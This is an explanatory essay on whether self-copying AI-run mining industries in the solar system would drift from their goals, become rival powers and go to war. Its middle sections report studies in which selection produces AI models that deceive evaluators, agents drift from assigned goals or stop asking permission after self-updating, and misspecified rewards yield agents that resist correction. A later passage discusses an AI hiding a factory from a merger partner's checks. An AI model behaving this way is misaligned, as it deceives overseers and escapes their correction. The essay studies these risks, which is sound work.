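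Suppose one factory in a million is the faster variant. Ordinary factories double in number every year, while the variant multiplies by 2.2, so it gains 10 per cent a year on the rest and would take 145 years to become as common. The growth could not last that long, because after about 61 years a single 100-tonne factory would have become an industry with the mass of Mercury. Only about one factory in 3,000 would then be the variant, so only a large advantage matters while the industry is growing. Metzger's point applies more strongly afterwards, when the factories compete for the same sunlight and go on replacing worn-out machines for centuries.

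People can also select which AIs multiply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which being aligned, meaning loyal to human aims, puts an AI at a disadvantage. If people treat all AIs alike, the aligned types disappear in the long run, provided the population includes a fully self-directed type to begin with. They decline faster when more AI generations fit into one human generation, and a factory that copies itself every year would fit in about 25. In the model, people can counter this decline by continuing to offer benefits that favour aligned AIs. Earth could do that by shipping chips only to colonies that obey.

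Rewarding the wrong thing could produce machines that are good at passing inspections. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates populations of AI models that pass on features with some variation while people test them. Most of the simulated testing strategies ended with deceptive models, which scored highly but had poor values. Only a combination of improving evaluators and changing tests produced significant gains on all three of the study's measures. A mining company that copied whichever factory sent the best reports could also select for deception, and the checks on copying would then preserve it.

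### Keeping one goal for millions of years

The most developed case for stable goals is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.

Digital storage with error correction can keep a very detailed statement of goals, or even a whole artificial mind, without losing any of it. AI systems could then run an institution that serves those goals. They don't retire or die, and their makers can test them in many situations before giving them power. If one starts to change as it learns, the others can compare it with the stored original and reset it. If the written goals don't settle a question, they can start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself,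 outsiders would be unlikely to stop it. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This claim makes the large assumptions that someone will build AGI and give it the intended goals from the start, and that no rival will be strong enough to destroy the institution. It also covers only what would be feasible, so it doesn't show that a mining company would pay for all the archives, tests and resets.

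The weakest step is the one from stored goals to behaviour. Whatever steers today's neural networks is mixed up with everything else they have learned. If an AI instead kept its goals in a separate file and consulted it before acting, protecting that file would be nearly enough. A perfect copy of the original mind will answer the same questions in the same way, but after 500 years a colony will face questions that nobody had thought of at launch. The fresh copy would have to learn a good deal about the new situation before it could judge, and its aims might shift as it learned. Resets limit how far its aims can shift, but they also throw away useful knowledge.

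The scheme would be easier to run in the solar system than among the stars. An archived original on Earth could answer a question from Neptune the same day, while a colony at another star would have to wait years for a reply or rely on its own archive. In this respect, a short radio delay makes stable goals more likely.

### Do today's AI systems keep their aims?

Nobody has watched an AI system work through generations of copying. Researchers have tested whether AI agents, which here means language models that take actions in software, keep to an assigned goal during a long task and stay safe as they learn.

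Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents tasks with more than 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). All the agents tended to drift further from their instructions when the task was long and other messages pushed them towards a competing goal. This seems to have happened partly because the agents increasingly continued patterns in the earlier text.

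Newer models drift less, but the improvement is limited. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation, in which an agent manages shares for an imaginary fund. The agent has instructions to maximise profit but receives news and messages that put pressure on it to cut emissions. The drift score is 0 if all the money is in shares that suit the goal and 1 if none of it is. In ten 30-step runs per model, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini scored close to 0.

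The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps of drift and continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test, where the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch back to profit, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered after taking over. Most of the others identified the right goal and bought the right shares with new money, but didn't sell the old ones.

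A machine that takes over a mine from its predecessor will read the predecessor's records, so it could pick up bad habits even if its own software is a perfect copy. Blank memories would prevent this, but with the drawback already mentioned. The evidence is limited to models from 2024 and 2025 in a ten-step test, and when Menon and colleagues tried a simulated hospital emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the setting. Some of the apparent drift was confusion, since GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once its instructions stated plainly that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held.

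Goals that are too stable can also be a problem. In another test, the researchers changed the assigned goal after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A colony that did this would ignore new orders even though its goals hadn't drifted.

Agents that rewrite parts of themselves are closer to a machine that learns for years after launch. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that could revise their own operating rules, memory procedures or tools. They ran 48 sequences of tasks on three models. The assistants first did ordinary jobs and updated themselves, then faced new tasks that could be done safely. Updating raised the completion rate from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent, but it also led to safety failures in 316 of 720 tests, compared with none for identical assistants that couldn't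 update.

That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers' software searched for tasks on which the updated assistant failed and the other did not. Across all the tasks the search tried, the updated assistants failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the others 833 times (24 per cent). The failures were also modest. One assistant rewrote a tool so that it hid private details only on request. Others turned a shortcut that had helped once into a general rule, or stopped asking for confirmation. None of this amounts to a new ultimate goal, but a mining machine that had learned to stop asking for permission would be harder to command.

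An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from ordinary success. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes an agent that solves a hard geometry problem with a tool. The agent then repeatedly solves easy problems without the tool, stops using it, and later gives a confident wrong answer to a problem that needed it. A digger that drops its rock-stability checks after a hundred days without incident would make the same mistake.

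Further training can also weaken safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that models trained on material they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the material contained nothing harmful. They proposed a short round of safety training afterwards as a remedy, and Earth could send this training by radio to probes within the solar system.

Some work is more encouraging. *SAHOO* (2026) presents a method that measures how far a model has drifted in each cycle of self-improvement and keeps safety rules in place even when relaxing them would improve performance. It reports steady gains on three types of task while alignment stayed stable, although its designers had not yet examined whether a system could fool the drift detector. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to read one model's written reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs while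 wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was in a tool the model had written, because the reasoning then looked harmless.

So learning is a much more plausible source of drift than copying errors. The experiments covered hours of work at most, and the agents had no chance to correct each other over years, so the results can't show how far a colony would drift in a decade.

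### One flaw, a million copies

A machine can also leave Earth with the wrong goal. Designers train an AI by rewarding something they can measure, which is never quite the thing they want. If they reward a digger for the tonnes recorded at the refinery, for example, it may learn to pursue a higher recorded figure rather than more metal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong training pressure on capable, general-purpose agents would tend to produce systems that pursue a mistaken goal and resist correction, because correction would interfere with that goal. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The argument is theoretical, and it concerns stronger optimisation than a simple digger would need. Tipler's warning about intelligent probes applies better to this case than to random mutation.

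Drift and an original flaw can cause the same average number of machines to go wrong, but the outcomes are very different. Suppose that each of a million factories has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drifting, independently of the others. About 1,000 will drift, in many different directions, and the other 999,000 will still do what Earth tells them. Their owners can find the odd ones by comparing them with the rest. Now suppose that copying is perfect, but the first factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. The average is again 1,000 bad factories, but there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that none are bad and a one-in-1,000 chance that all million are.

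If all the factories shared the same flaw, comparing them would not reveal it, and the error checks would preserve it along with everything else. A single signed update could repair them all within hours if they still accepted updates, whereas factories that had drifted in 1,000 different ways might need 1,000 different repairs. If they refused the update, Earth would face a million machines with the same wrong aim. Those machines could cooperate if they all aimed to maximise the total amount of nickel in existence, but they would have a reason to fight if each aimed to maximise the nickel in its own store.

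## Would rival powers form, or would one own the solar system?

The fourth claim is that machines on different worlds become rival powers, or empires. An empire here means territory, energy and machines controlled under one set of aims, which may belong to a government, a company or the machines themselves. A mine on Ceres that takes orders from a company in Texas is part of that company's empire. It becomes a separate empire only if it stops following the company's orders and can keep control of its ice and sunlight.

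*The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that whoever starts first will grow so fast that it owns the solar system before anyone else matters. The opposing prediction is that several powers will get started and none will be able to take over the rest. If there is only one owner, claim 4 is false and most of the wars in claim 5 would not happen, because the owner would have nobody left to fight except perhaps Earth.

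### What a head start is worth

Suppose two industries both double in a time T, and one starts earlier by a time L. While both keep doubling, the leader is larger by a factor of

2^(L/T).

| Doubling time | One month's lead | One year's lead | Five years' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.01 times | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 2 times | 32 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | About 4,000 times | About 10¹⁸ times |

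If industry doubles every year, a power with a year's lead is twice the size of its rival, and countries that unequal live side by side today. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the first power about 4,000 times larger. After five years of monthly doubling, a 100-tonne factory would have grown into an industry with a third of the mass of Mercury, and a rival who started then would have little chance of competing. The prediction of a single owner therefore depends on the doubling time, which nobody yet knows.

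A larger start can also have the same effect as an earlier one. In a podcast released in November 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. If everyone else shared the remaining 1 per cent, the American industry in space would start 99 times as large. That lead is equivalent to about 6.6 doublings, which would take 6.6 years if the industry doubled every year but 6.6 months if it doubled every month. So the faster the machines copy themselves, the more the starting date matters relative to the number of rockets.

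Equal doubling times keep the ratio between the two industries fixed. The leader pulls further ahead only if its growth rate rises with its size, as it might if a larger economy improved its technology sooner. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the pace. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, with k at 0.01 per year. After 25 years the larger is three times the size of the smaller, after 40 years six times, and after 49 years 51 times. (The formula gives an infinite economy in year 50, so something must interrupt the growth before then.) A factory that copies one fixed design doesn't grow like this. It doubles at a steady rate at best, and so the widening lead depends on continual invention.

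### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for taking the Sun's energy comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, which would require a great deal of power. They proposed dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power launchers that throw rock and metal into space, where other machines make it into collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the launchers can throw more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

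- a third of the sunlight that strikes a collector reaches Mercury as useful power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram;
- half of the material is fit to use;
- it takes five years to make the material into collectors and put them in orbit.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of it leaving in the last four years.

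The area of collectors doubles roughly once every eight months on average, although new collectors take five years to start work. Each square kilometre of working collectors can launch the material for about 130 more each year, so the industry waits five years and then grows more than a hundredfold within a year. The last collectors come into use about 36 years after the start, by which time the area has doubled 55 times. At that average pace, a power with a one-year lead would have 2.8 times its rival's collector area, and one with a five-year lead would have about 180 times as much.

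Armstrong and Sandberg described what known physics allows, without claiming that anyone was about to do it. Even as physics, the plan has a heat problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that if the planet received the Sun's whole output, it could shed that much energy only at about 97,000 kelvin. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin. If every joule spent on lifting releases another as heat on the ground, and the surface has to stay below 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of iron and rock, removing the planet would take about 840 years. With launchers that worked at 4,000 kelvin, it would take about 53 years. Growth would be exponential for roughly two decades and then level off.

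The blog post suggests mining asteroids instead, since they are cooler and widely scattered. But the whole asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass. If half of it were usable and the collectors surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance, they could weigh at most 28 grams per square metre, about a third as much as office paper. Such collectors may be possible, but they would be harder to build than Armstrong and Sandberg's, which weigh nearly four kilograms per square metre.

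*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* describes a more modest design, a swarm around Mars that could supply 18.35 terawatts, the world's power consumption in 2019, within fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply about seven trillion times as much power in less time.

### The case for one owner

Some writers on space governance divide the contest for the future into three stages. First, somebody might gain control of the Earth using AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody might gain control of the Sun's energy. If nobody does that either, the contest moves out to other stars. One set of guesses is that the outcome is about 70 per cent decided in the first stage, 30 per cent in the second and almost not at all in the third. A power that held the Sun could stop others from leaving for the stars or overtake them, since it would have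 far more energy for launching ships.

The first company to mine asteroids on a large scale might come to dominate the solar system almost by accident. It would build solar panels from what it mined, use their power to mine faster, and already own the best sites by the time others saw what was happening. Even an incomplete swarm of solar collectors could give its owner a decisive advantage. A swarm that captured one-thousandth of the Sun's output and converted a third of it into usable power would supply about seven billion times as much as the world used in 2019. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, a builder reaches that point about four-fifths of the way through the construction time, so it collects comparatively little energy for most of the project.

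MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare this race with Russia's expansion. Russia was a regional power in the sixteenth century. It took an enormous territory, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it remains powerful largely because it kept that land after its technical lead ended. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a country that took most of the rest could dominate all the others without attacking them or making them poorer.

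They add that gravity gives an advantage to whoever is already in space. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth takes at least 63 megajoules, about 22 times as much as lifting it off the Moon. Forethought's list of first-mover advantages for its podcast includes mass that doesn't have to be launched from Earth, scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from mistakes. Parrack and Davidson also discussed whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" by locking rivals out of space. Locking them out would be much more likely than growth alone to turn a lead into ownership.

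Collectors closer to the Sun also shade those further out, which gives each owner an incentive to move inwards, but heat limits how close they can get. A plain black sheet settles at about 330 kelvin at the Earth's distance from the Sun and about 1,050 kelvin at a tenth of that distance. At five million kilometres, it would be hot enough to melt iron. The owner with the most heat-resistant collectors could therefore place them closest to the Sun and would get the light.

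That needn't be the first power to start, however. The area needed to surround the Sun shrinks with the square of the distance, so a swarm at half the leader's distance needs only a quarter as many collectors. With the industry doubling every eight months, a rival building there could start 16 months later and finish at the same time.

### Three objections

Critics of the three-stage account doubt that the second stage would decide much. Anyone who could build a self-replicating industry on an asteroid could presumably build one in Nevada, where spare parts and customers are nearby. Every government with the technology would see how much it would lose by waiting a year, and would start at once. On this view, the race would be over, or nearly over, before the first collector reached orbit.

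The Earth has limited room for industrial growth. If people used about 660 times as much energy as they did in 2019, the waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight the planet absorbs and would warm it by about six degrees, not counting any effect on clouds or ice. Energy use on Earth can therefore double a little over nine times before the heat becomes intolerable. A complete Dyson swarm would allow about 33 more doublings. A country that was behind on Earth could in theory overtake the leader in space, but only if the leader, which would have the most rockets, neglected to go there.

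A more basic objection is that the technology is nowhere near ready, since people have so far made only a little oxygen on Mars. Supporters of the three-stage account suggest construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but these are personal guesses that depend on AI doing most of the engineering. If AI can't shorten the work that much, the Mercury plan describes only where a race might lead in some later century.

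The third objection is that a builder could keep its project secret. It might pass the work off as ordinary mining, keep its thin collectors turned edge-on towards Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun. But developing the machines would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and an effort that size is difficult to hide. Spacecraft can also observe the region behind the Sun, and in 2011 NASA's two STEREO probes had the whole Sun in view. The collectors' heat would reveal the project in any case. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, they would radiate as much heat as the whole Earth about 20 years before the swarm was finished. Secrecy could last for a few years at the start, when rivals could still catch up by spending more.

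### What would keep rivals alive

The simplest protection against a single owner is for rivals to start at about the same time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that several major technology companies have announced plans to run AI computers in orbit. These companies have different shareholders and already compete. The United States and China both plan industry on the Moon. If the leading two start within a year of each other with similar amounts of equipment, and their machines take a year to double, neither will be more than about twice as large as the other.

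Countries that fall behind can also copy the leader's technology, which Forethought gives as the most convincing reason to doubt that one country would outgrow the world. Buying a better refinery and taking it apart is much quicker than inventing one. To prevent this, the leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, at considerable cost. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets will be easier to keep when AIs do all the research, because there will be no employees to bribe. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, but those are big assumptions for a small nation.

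Trade among the followers also helps them keep up with the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would grow as one larger economy and could outgrow the United States. Forethought therefore argues that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. The United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

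The members of a bloc that did this would have to worry about each other. In a Forethought thought experiment, 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners can then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. The same fear could restrain an alliance of colonies, but not a single government with firm control of all its sites.

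Growth also slows when a site is full. Suppose power A lands 100 tonnes of machinery on an asteroid, and five years later power B lands the same amount on another. Both industries double every year. Each asteroid has enough metal and sunlight for about 105 million tonnes of machines, which an industry reaches after 20 doublings.

| Years since A landed | A's industry | B's industry | A's advantage |
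|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 3,200 tonnes | 32 times |
| 20 | 105 million tonnes | 3.3 million tonnes | 32 times |
| 22 | 105 million tonnes | 13 million tonnes | 8 times |
| 24 | 105 million tonnes | 52 million tonnes | 2 times |
| 25 | 105 million tonnes | 105 million tonnes | None |

A's advantage lasts for 20 years and disappears over the next five. But if A and B had landed on the same asteroid and taken whatever they could reach, A would have had 97 per cent of the machines when the room ran out. Scarcity helps the follower only if it has its own site. Even with separate asteroids, A has five years in which it is larger than B and has no room left to grow at home, and it could spend that time taking B's asteroid or all the empty ones nearby. So the outcome depends on whether anyone divides up the sites beforehand and whether A respects the division. Forethought leaves open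 whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output would get 60 per cent of the solar system or more than 90 per cent.

It would be hard to occupy every site quickly because travel is slow. The asteroid belt has over a million bodies more than a kilometre across. A fast-growing industry could put a 100-tonne station on each of them with 105 million tonnes of material. But opposite sides of the belt are about 800 million kilometres apart, and a ship averaging 10 kilometres a second would take two and a half years to cross. If the leader had begun on the near side, a follower that set out from Earth a year later could still reach the far side first. Years-long journeys would limit how fast territory grows even if machines double in months, so the figure of 4,000 for a year's lead overstates how much territory the leader could take.

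Rivals may last simply because they existed before anyone left Earth. Governments and companies with armies, courts and allies at home will own the first colonies. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space companies with the European East India companies, which gained market power and exploited unclear laws until the line between business and government blurred. Several of those companies competed for decades, partly because a state backed each one. If the colonies inherit their owners' quarrels, claim 4 could come true even with every machine obeying its orders.

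On this evidence, several powers seem more likely than one if the number of machines doubles about once a year and the main competitors start within a year or two of each other. One owner becomes likely if the number doubles about once a month and one competitor has a full year's head start, or if the leader uses force to keep the others out. Neither outcome depends on radio delay, which is probably too short to produce separate powers among the planets, though it might do so at different stars.

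### Would copies act as one?

If one company's AI runs every colony, the colonies may all start with the same mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replace its workforce with fresh copies. Its governors would then all share the same goals and be replaced before they could grow ambitious, an advantage no past ruler had.

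Sameness alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. Machines that each want the most nickel in their own store will compete, even if their software is identical.

Identical machines with selfish aims could still have a reason to cooperate. Suppose copies on two neighbouring asteroids must each decide whether to share a deposit of ice between them or seize it. If both share, each gains 3. If both seize, they waste ice and effort, and each gains 1. If only one seizes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each copy gains more by seizing, so ordinary self-interest leads both to seize and gain only 1. But two exact copies in exactly the same position will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and a copy that reasons this way will share.

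Decision theorists disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. It also works only while the two copies face the same choice. If the ice lies on one copy's asteroid, that copy is deciding whether to give it up and the other whether to take it, so neither can predict the other's choice just from knowing that they think alike.

The most direct cause of rivalry between copies of an AI would be different owners. Two mining companies can license the same AI, and it will bargain hard for each of them, as two lawyers from the same school do for opposing clients. It would do otherwise only if its makers built in some higher loyalty, and neither company would want to pay for an adviser that served the other.

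Copies with the same owner could still be divided by local interests. If the owner tells each colony to produce as much as it can, the copy managing Ceres has reason to request chips that the copy managing Mercury also needs, and to exaggerate its results. Large companies have the same problem with their divisions. The owner could instead reward the colonies' total output, but then it would be harder to tell which manager had done well.

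Experience changes copies more slowly, but its effects are harder to prevent. After ten years among unreliable machines, one copy may become suspicious of messages, while its twin elsewhere has learned to trust them. Menon's agents picked up bad habits from a predecessor's records, which suggests that shared software isn't enough to keep behaviour the same. Unlike copies at different stars, copies in the solar system could compare experiences every few hours, although very fast minds would have more subjective time to diverge between messages.

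### Trade and merger

Separate powers could trade instead of trying to conquer each other. A solar panel near Mercury receives about 51 times as much light as one near Ceres. Ceres has a great deal of water, while Mercury has only some ice in polar craters. A power on Mercury could sell metal, or the results of long calculations sent by radio, and buy water from a power on Ceres. Both would have more than if each made everything itself.

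Economists have shown that even a power that is better at producing everything gains by trading with a weaker one, but not that it gains more by trading than by taking over. If the leader's collectors produce ten times as much power as the follower's from the same sunlight, the leader might buy what the follower makes, but it would get more by replacing the follower's collectors with its own. Trade best protects a weak power whose skills would be lost in a conquest. If the leader's machines can copy any skill, it has less reason to preserve the weaker power.

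Each power's goals matter as much as what it can sell. Suppose capacity doubles every month and the follower starts a year late, ending up with only one part in 4,000 of the Sun's output. If it converts a third of that into usable power, it still has about 1.7 billion times the power the world used in 2019. A government that wanted a comfortable life for its citizens would have far more than it needed and little to gain by risking it in a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly that a smaller share of a much larger total can be worth more than a gamble on the whole. That argument does not apply to a machine whose goal is to acquire as much nickel as possible, because it would always seek more.

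Two powers that would both gain from an agreement may still fail to make one, because neither trusts the other to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could help. Two countries might verifiably restrict their automated forces so that those forces could not break a treaty, or have a separate "treaty bot" enforce it. AI delegates could examine each other's secrets, agree on terms, and then forget everything except the deal.

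Two AIs could go further and merge. They would design a successor that served both sets of aims, in proportion to what each side brought. If U is how well an outcome serves the first AI's aims and V how well it serves the second's, the successor would try to maximise

wU + (1 − w)V,

where w is the first AI's agreed weight. An AI that wanted nickel and one that wanted to prove theorems could both do well out of this, since one mainly needs metal and the other silicon and power. They would save whatever they had been spending on guarding against each other. Two AIs that both wanted nickel in their own stores would have nothing to settle except the value of w.

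Making sure that the other side really hands over is the difficult part. Each AI could send its successor's complete software to the other by radio and have it checked the same day, but checking the hardware would take years because every site would have to be visited. If an AI kept one small factory on an unwatched asteroid and its capacity doubled every year, the AI could have a vast industry again in 20 years.

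## Would Earth, the colonies and the machines go to war?

Rivalry alone is not enough to support the fifth claim, because two powers can both want an asteroid for centuries without fighting over it. Three writers give reasons why rivals in space would go to war. Émile P. Torres argues that colonies would grow too different to trust each other. Daniel Deudney argues that they would have the weapons to destroy each other and no government to restrain them. Forrest Landry argues that Earth and an independent Mars would each have reason to strike first.

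### Colonies that grow apart

The philosopher Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018, and in a summary for Nautilus, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), that settlers on different worlds would evolve apart. They would change partly through natural selection but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too, until one species might doubt that another was conscious. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, neighbours who can't read each other's intentions arm themselves in case of attack. Each then sees the other's defences as a possible plan of attack and arms further, even if both want peace.

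People on Earth protect themselves from attack by accepting a government that punishes attackers. Torres argues that no government could do this across space because it would respond too late. A signal from Earth to the planet Gliese 581 d, for example, takes about 20 years. In Torres's view, the threat of retaliation would also fail. With perhaps billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked, and a strong enough weapon might leave nobody to retaliate. A species that merely feared a future attack would then have reason to attack first.

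Torres's argument depends heavily on the distances between stars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that delays of minutes and hours are "rather trivial". In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres describes. He calls it naive to think that a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly conflict.

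Ćirković is right about messages, since a government on Earth would hear of an attack on Mars within 22 minutes. But police sent from Earth would take at least six months to arrive, much longer than Torres's three weeks. A government of the solar system would therefore need to station forces near every colony before trouble started.

The philosopher John Danaher sets out Torres's reasoning as numbered premises in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). He thinks it shows at most that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He also thinks isolation would make colonies safer, because those that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about. "Why should I care about what my neighbours 200 light years away are doing?" he asks. This argument is weaker inside the solar system, where everyone uses the same Sun and one owner's collectors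 can shade another's.

Torres and Deudney write mainly about human colonists and their altered descendants. Fenwick notes in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022) that Deudney says little in his book about how AI would affect the settlement of space. If the colonists are machines, the slow separation of species hardly matters. Two mines with the same software might stay alike for decades, though if their owners are rivals they might be opponents from the first day.

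Ćirković argues that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, so minds that did not evolve that way needn't have them. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would hate strangers, but a machine whose goal is to collect as much nickel as possible has a reason to take its neighbour's ore even without those instincts. Ćirković also writes that an AI devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and so would be more likely to leave descendants. If so, competition between machines would bring back some of the selection that he expects them to escape.

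### Asteroids as weapons

Deudney is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) is closer to the five claims than Torres's article is, because its rival colonies are mostly inside the solar system. He thinks nobody could govern the colonies together, and that they would compete for resources and grow apart. He also thinks Earth would be especially vulnerable because it sits at the bottom of a deep gravity well. George Perkovich's review in Issues in Science and Technology, *An Inflection Point for Space*, quotes him comparing a Mars colony to "the first cancer cell that appears in a human body", dangerous because of what it would grow into. Deudney wants people to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries.

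One of the weapons Deudney fears most is an asteroid steered towards Earth. Open Forum's *Planet wars* traces the idea to 1964, when Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed a "planetoid bomb" as the ultimate deterrent. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft rammed a small asteroid moon and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Anyone who can deflect asteroids may eventually be able to steer one into Earth. Deudney took up the subject again in *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023).

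Al Globus, who favours space settlement, replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. A defender has to delay or advance an incoming asteroid by only a few minutes to make it miss, whereas an attacker has to get its whole path right. If the attacker's push is wrong by one centimetre per second, the asteroid will be about 3,000 kilometres from where it should be after ten years, and orbital motion typically triples that error, which is enough to miss the Earth.

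An attacker could fit an asteroid with engines to correct its course, but that would make the attack easier to detect. Globus adds that a particular target might not come within reach of a large asteroid for hundreds of years, and that a settlement in orbit could move out of the way. Nuclear weapons are smaller, easier to aim and easier to hide. He concedes that an industry that routinely moved asteroids could learn to aim them, though he expects miners to take their factories to the asteroid instead. A spy might also conceal a changed orbit, so he suggests that several independent organisations track asteroids.

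This view seems to be gaining support. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to quote a warning that deliberate asteroid deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century, but in December 2024 it revised that page to reflect the arguments in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*.

Globus's best objections apply to natural asteroids, which an attacker would have to use from their existing orbits. A self-replicating industry could make projectiles of a chosen size and launch them on a chosen date.

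In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) disputes the claim that space is too big to govern. He writes that by Deudney's measure of "effective distance", the time a message takes to arrive, the solar system is much smaller than the United States was in 1787. A message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks then, while one from Earth takes about five hours to reach Pluto. The American states still formed a federal government, although Crawford acknowledges that they later fought a catastrophic civil war.

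He agrees with Deudney that expansion without government would be dangerous, but thinks people can build the institutions to prevent it. His comparison works well for passing laws but less well for enforcing them, because ships are much slower than messages.

### How much warning a victim would get

Landry's argument, quoted in Remmelt's *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (2023), relies more directly on radio delay. Landry argues that limited communication will make first the cultures and then the technologies of Earth and Mars drift apart. Eventually neither will know what weapons the other has, only that the other could destroy it at any moment without warning. Landry concludes that one of them will "for sure" strike first.

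The first steps of the argument are weak. Slow mail between Britain and Australia didn't make Australians want to attack Britain. People on Mars and Earth could read the same news on the same day, and travel between the planets to work or study. Landry has replied that he means differences that build up over hundreds or thousands of years, but nobody can predict much about either world on that timescale. Hiding a weapon doesn't require great distance, since governments a few hundred kilometres apart hide weapons from each other.

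The claim that an attack would come without warning can be checked with arithmetic. If a projectile travels at speed v across a distance D, and somebody sees the launch, the victim has a warning time of

D/v − D/c,

where c is again the speed of light. The table takes D as two Earth–Sun distances, about 300 million kilometres. The last column gives the mass that would carry about 108 megatons of energy at each speed, roughly twice the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded.

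| Weapon | Travel time | Warning if somebody sees the launch | Mass for about 108 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile at 30 km/s | 115 days | 115 days | 1,000,000 tonnes |
| Projectile at 300 km/s | 11.5 days | 11.5 days | 10,000 tonnes |
| Projectile at 3,000 km/s | 28 hours | 27 hours | 100 tonnes |
| Projectile at 30,000 km/s | 2.8 hours | 2.5 hours | 1 tonne |
| Laser | 17 minutes | None | Not applicable |

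The signal delay is 17 minutes in every row. It takes away about one ten-thousandth of the warning for the slowest projectile and a tenth for the fastest. To get real surprise out of the delay, an attacker would need a weapon that travels at close to the speed of light. (At 30 kilometres a second, an ordinary spacecraft engine would already struggle with a million tonnes.)

All this assumes that somebody sees the launch. *Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern, notes that a telescope could detect something like the Space Shuttle manoeuvring as far away as the asteroid belt. Accelerating the million-tonne projectile would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules even with no losses, or three days' output from the solar roof of a 105-million-tonne lunar factory. An attacker could reduce the risk of detection by pushing gently, blackening the projectile or launching from behind the Sun. Earth might then see it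 only weeks or days before impact, because of poor telescopes rather than radio delay.

A laser beam gives no warning, because it travels as fast as the light that would reveal it. But it also spreads. The spot it makes on a distant target is roughly

λD/d

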